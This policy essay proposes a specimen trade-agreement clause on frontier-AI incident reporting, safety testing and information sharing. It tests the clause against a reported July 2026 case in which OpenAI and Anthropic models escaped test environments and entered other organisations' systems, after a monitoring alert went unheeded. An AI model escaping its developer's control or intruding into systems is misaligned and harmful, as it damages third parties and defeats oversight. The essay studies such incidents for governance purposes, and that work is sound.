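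In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval of the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific found that six of the region's nine agreements with dedicated AI provisions don't specify which international frameworks governments should follow. They recommend training, technical assistance and wider membership rather than new duties. The Commission serves the region's governments, many of them in developing countries, and provides several of the tools they recommend.

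Officials from eleven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan, helped draft the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement*. Under its AI article, governments "should cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices. The only "shall" in the article concerns automated decisions in areas such as customs and licensing. The source-code article is stricter, requiring a regulator that wants to see code to give written notice, consider less intrusive methods that the company suggests, and ordinarily issue a reasoned decision within 90 days. These requirements are a surprising choice for countries that mostly import AI, because they give foreign developers several ways to slow regulators down.

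The software industry's version is *Model Digital Trade Provisions on Cross-Border Data and Digital Trust*, which the trade association BSA wrote for the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. Its firmest rules would stop governments from restricting data flows or demanding source code, except in certain cases. On AI, governments would only have to "encourage" companies to manage risks. But safety institutes would benefit from its idea that governments give adequate notice of new testing rules for digital services, which WTO rules on services don't require.

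In the newest proposal, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament asks the European Commission to include cooperation on AI regulation in all future digital trade agreements and to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. It also wants independent researchers to have access to source code, which developers would probably resist. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission.

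Only Kushe and Mugdha would require governments to warn each other about AI incidents, and they don't suggest a deadline.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It is written for two governments that each have a safety institute and are negotiating a digital trade agreement, as Canada and the EU may soon be.

> **1. Scope and definitions.** This Article covers frontier models, as defined in the annex, including those still in training or testing. It also covers information that a Party holds. A "serious incident" is an event in which a frontier model enters another organisation's computer system without permission, escapes its developer's control, or gives substantial help to someone who causes or attempts large-scale harm.

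The words "still training or testing" are there to avoid a dispute like the one over the EU's AI Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during a developer's own tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act also leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to be covered. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on one security incident, known as "RubyGems".

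Negotiators could instead leave "serious" undefined, as current agreements do with "safe", or put a computing threshold in the treaty itself. A threshold is clear but would soon be out of date, so it belongs in the annex. The definition leaves out failed break-ins, because officials would stop reading the alerts if there were too many. It includes cases where a model escapes its developer's control without harming anyone outside, since these may be the best early warnings.

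The clause includes the sentence on information that a Party holds because the usual exclusion for government information could otherwise cover an institute's test results. The Digital Cooperation Organization's model also contains this exclusion.

> **2. Contact.** Each Party shall name its safety institute as its contact for this Article and ensure that the other Party can reach it at any time. If the institute cannot receive secret material, the Party shall also name an office that can.

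Trade ministries usually serve as the contact point, but their staff can't judge whether an alert about a model is urgent. A national cyber security team is a better choice, particularly for a small country, because it already answers calls at night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people (168 hours a week divided by 35 hours per person), which is a lot for a small institute. The clause therefore requires only that someone can be reached, and the institute could forward its calls to the cyber team.

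> **3. Incidents.** Each Party shall notify the other of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and shall send a fuller report within 30 days. From the second anniversary of this Agreement, each Party shall require developers that operate in its territory to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours of discovering them.

A softer deadline, such as "without undue delay", would give governments time to check the facts but also an excuse to wait. The 24-hour limit comes from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The first AI notice could be just two sentences, provided it named the model and someone to call.

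The duty to notify covers every serious incident, not just those that affect the other country. This will produce some unnecessary notices, but a government often can't tell at first where the victims are.

The second sentence matters more, because a government can share only the information it has. It uses Kushe and Mugdha's idea of setting a date on which a promise becomes a duty, and two years should be enough to pass a law. The United States has no federal reporting law, so it would probably refuse to sign. Negotiators could then replace "require" with "encourage", but the partner government would learn only what companies chose to report.

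> **4. Evaluation methods.** At least twice a year, the institutes shall exchange methods for evaluating frontier models, including the prompts, settings, tools and grading rules needed to repeat a test. Each Party remains free to run its own tests.

Exchanging only scores would be easier but much less useful. Meltzer's proposal for mutual recognition of audits is more ambitious, but testing methods aren't settled enough for it yet. If the exchanges go well, the two governments could later recognize each other's audits in a stable area, such as how developers guard their model weights.

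> **5. Sensitive findings.** The sender shall decide who may see a finding. If the receiver asks to pass it to someone who can fix the problem, the sender shall answer within 24 hours. Neither Party shall use the trade committee to send details that could help an attacker. A Party may withhold a finding to protect its essential security, but shall tell the other that it has done so.

The simplest alternative is the confidentiality rule that trade agreements already use for business information, but it is too loose for a working jailbreak. The specimen clause instead lets the sender decide whether the recipient may pass the information on, as intelligence partners do. It also sets a deadline for the sender's answer, so that the rule doesn't keep a warning from the company that could act on it.

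Governments will insist on the right to withhold findings, which is a large loophole. Requiring them to say when they are withholding something narrows it slightly and lets the partner ask again through intelligence channels.

> **6. Right to test.** No provision of this Agreement on source code, data transfers or server location shall prevent a Party from requiring access to a frontier model, its code, its weights or its test records for a safety evaluation, at any stage of the model's life. The Party shall treat foreign and domestic developers alike and shall keep what it receives secure.

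BSA's text and the Digital Cooperation Organization's both allow access to source code only for a "specific" investigation, inspection or similar procedure, which makes routine testing legally risky. Leaving out the source-code clause would be simpler, but companies would lose their protection against governments that want code for other reasons. A narrow exception for safety tests keeps most of that protection.

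The clause doesn't require a government to take its own copy of the weights, which would add to the risk of theft. This part has limited reach, because an agreement between Canada and the EU wouldn't change what Canada owes American developers under the USMCA.

> **7. Technical annex.** The annex shall define a frontier model, give examples of serious incidents, provide a reporting template and name one joint task for the coming year. The institutes shall review it every year. The Parties may amend it by an exchange of letters but shall not use it to add duties.

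The clause includes a joint task because cooperation under CETA worked best when regulators had a defined job. The first year's task could be to compare how the two institutes test whether AI agents stay within their instructions.

Negotiators could make the annex expire unless the governments renewed it, which would force officials to pay attention to it. But one missed deadline would leave the treaty without a definition of a frontier model, so it seems safer to keep the old annex in force until a new one replaces it. The ban on new obligations should reassure parliaments that officials can't use the annex to bypass them.

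> **8. The Network.** The institutes shall use the published guidance of the Network, or of any successor, as a starting point for their methods. They shall offer the Network any method they develop under this Article, unless it is sensitive. The Parties shall not create a separate testing body.

Kushe and Mugdha's standing committee would give AI more attention than a general trade committee does, but would also take up more of the testers' time. The specimen leaves formal decisions to the agreement's existing committee and technical work to the institutes.

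The phrase "starting point" is deliberately weak, because governments will be reluctant to bind themselves to guidance that other countries can change. Including "any successor" is a sensible precaution, because the Network has already changed its name once.

> **9. Disputes.** A panel may decide whether a Party has named a contact, met the incident deadlines and adopted the reporting rule. It shall publish its decision but shall not authorise tariffs. The Parties shall settle other disagreements about this Article by consultation. A Party may rely on the right to test as a defence in any dispute under this Agreement.

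A panel of trade lawyers can check whether a notice arrived on time, but it is poorly equipped to decide whether a finding was too dangerous to share. Full dispute settlement would give the clause more force, but it might make governments slower to admit they knew about an incident, and a tariff imposed a year later wouldn't help anyone whose systems had been broken into. Under the Digital Cooperation Organization's model, a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree, so a government that had broken its promise could refuse.

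Rulings that are not backed by tariffs can still have some effect. In January 2021 a panel under the EU–Korea trade agreement, which had no power to authorise tariffs, found that parts of South Korea's trade union law broke the country's labour commitments. Korea ratified three international labour conventions a few months later, though it was already preparing to do so.

### Would it have helped in July 2026?

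In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion the following week without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own.

OpenAI (2026) describes working with Hugging Face and outside security experts, and notifying other affected services. It doesn't mention notifying a government, though the company may have done so privately.

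Suppose first that only Canada and the EU had the clause. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required. If the report concerned the Hugging Face incident, the EU's AI Office would have had to tell Canada's safety institute within a day of learning of the incident. But the EU seems to have learned of it from OpenAI's public statement, which Canadians could read too. Canada would have gained a fuller report within 30 days, but no early warning.

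The result is better if the United States had also signed and had a reporting law in force. American officials would then have had to warn the EU and Canada, but how early depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident:

| When the 72 hours start | OpenAI tells the US institute by | The US institute tells its partners by | Compared with the public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, an internal alert | 30 June | 1 July | 20 days earlier |
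| 11 July, the incident date | 14 July | 15 July | 6 days earlier |
| 21 July, the public statement | 21 July | 22 July | 1 day later |

The first row is possible but unlikely. A monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff who thought the test could continue would hardly have reported a serious incident. The annex could help by giving examples of a model escaping control, but someone would still have to recognise one at the time. The last row assumes that OpenAI told the government nothing before it told the public, so the treaty notice would have arrived after the news.

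A few days' warning could still have helped other developers. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. The company went through more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems. If governments had passed an earlier warning to developers, Anthropic and others might have started looking sooner.

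Governments could also have helped to find victims. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). If that organisation was in a partner country, that country's institute or cyber security team might have known whom to call.

The 30-day report would have included some details missing from the first announcements. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes how, on 24 July, outside experts were publicly asking OpenAI for more information. If American officials learned of the incident on 21 July, their report would have been due by 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. That is a modest gain, but partners could also have received details too sensitive to publish.

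The clause would have left several things unchanged:

- **The intrusions themselves.** It doesn't regulate how developers isolate their tests.
- **Anthropic's earlier incidents.** The first dates from April, but the company didn't find it until July, and no deadline can start before someone discovers the problem.
- **Testing of unreleased models.** One of OpenAI's models was a research prototype that it never planned to release. The right to test would have let a government demand access to it, but a government that tests models only before release would never have asked.
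- **Countries outside the agreement.** Thailand's national cyber security team published a bulletin on 31 July that relayed OpenAI's public updates, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The clause wouldn't have entitled it to anything earlier.

### Which parts have precedents?

Most of the machinery already exists in treaties, but governments haven't applied it to frontier models:

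| Part | Closest precedent | No known precedent in a trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope and definitions** | EU–Singapore names safe AI as a policy aim | Definitions of a frontier model and a serious AI incident |
| **Contact** | CETA's contact points | A safety institute in that role |
| **Incidents** | The 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations; CETA's product alerts | A fixed deadline for AI incidents |
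| **Evaluation methods** | UK–Singapore's promise to try to exchange information on AI | A duty to share enough detail to repeat a test |
| **Sensitive findings** | Confidentiality rules in CETA and EU–Singapore | Rules for findings that could help an attacker |
| **Right to test** | Source-code exceptions in EU–Singapore and UK–India | An exception that names model weights and safety evaluations |
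| **Technical annex** | CETA's amendable annexes | A yearly review by safety institutes |
| **The Network** | EU–Singapore's reference to a separate Digital Partnership | A reference to the Network |
| **Disputes** | EU–Korea's labour panel | Published rulings on AI incident notices |

The right to test may be the easiest of the important parts to obtain, because negotiators like to copy earlier treaties and the EU and Britain have each already accepted something close to it. The reporting rule for developers will be much harder, because governments would have to pass a law as well as sign a treaty. Without that rule, a government might have nothing to report when the 24-hour deadline matters most.
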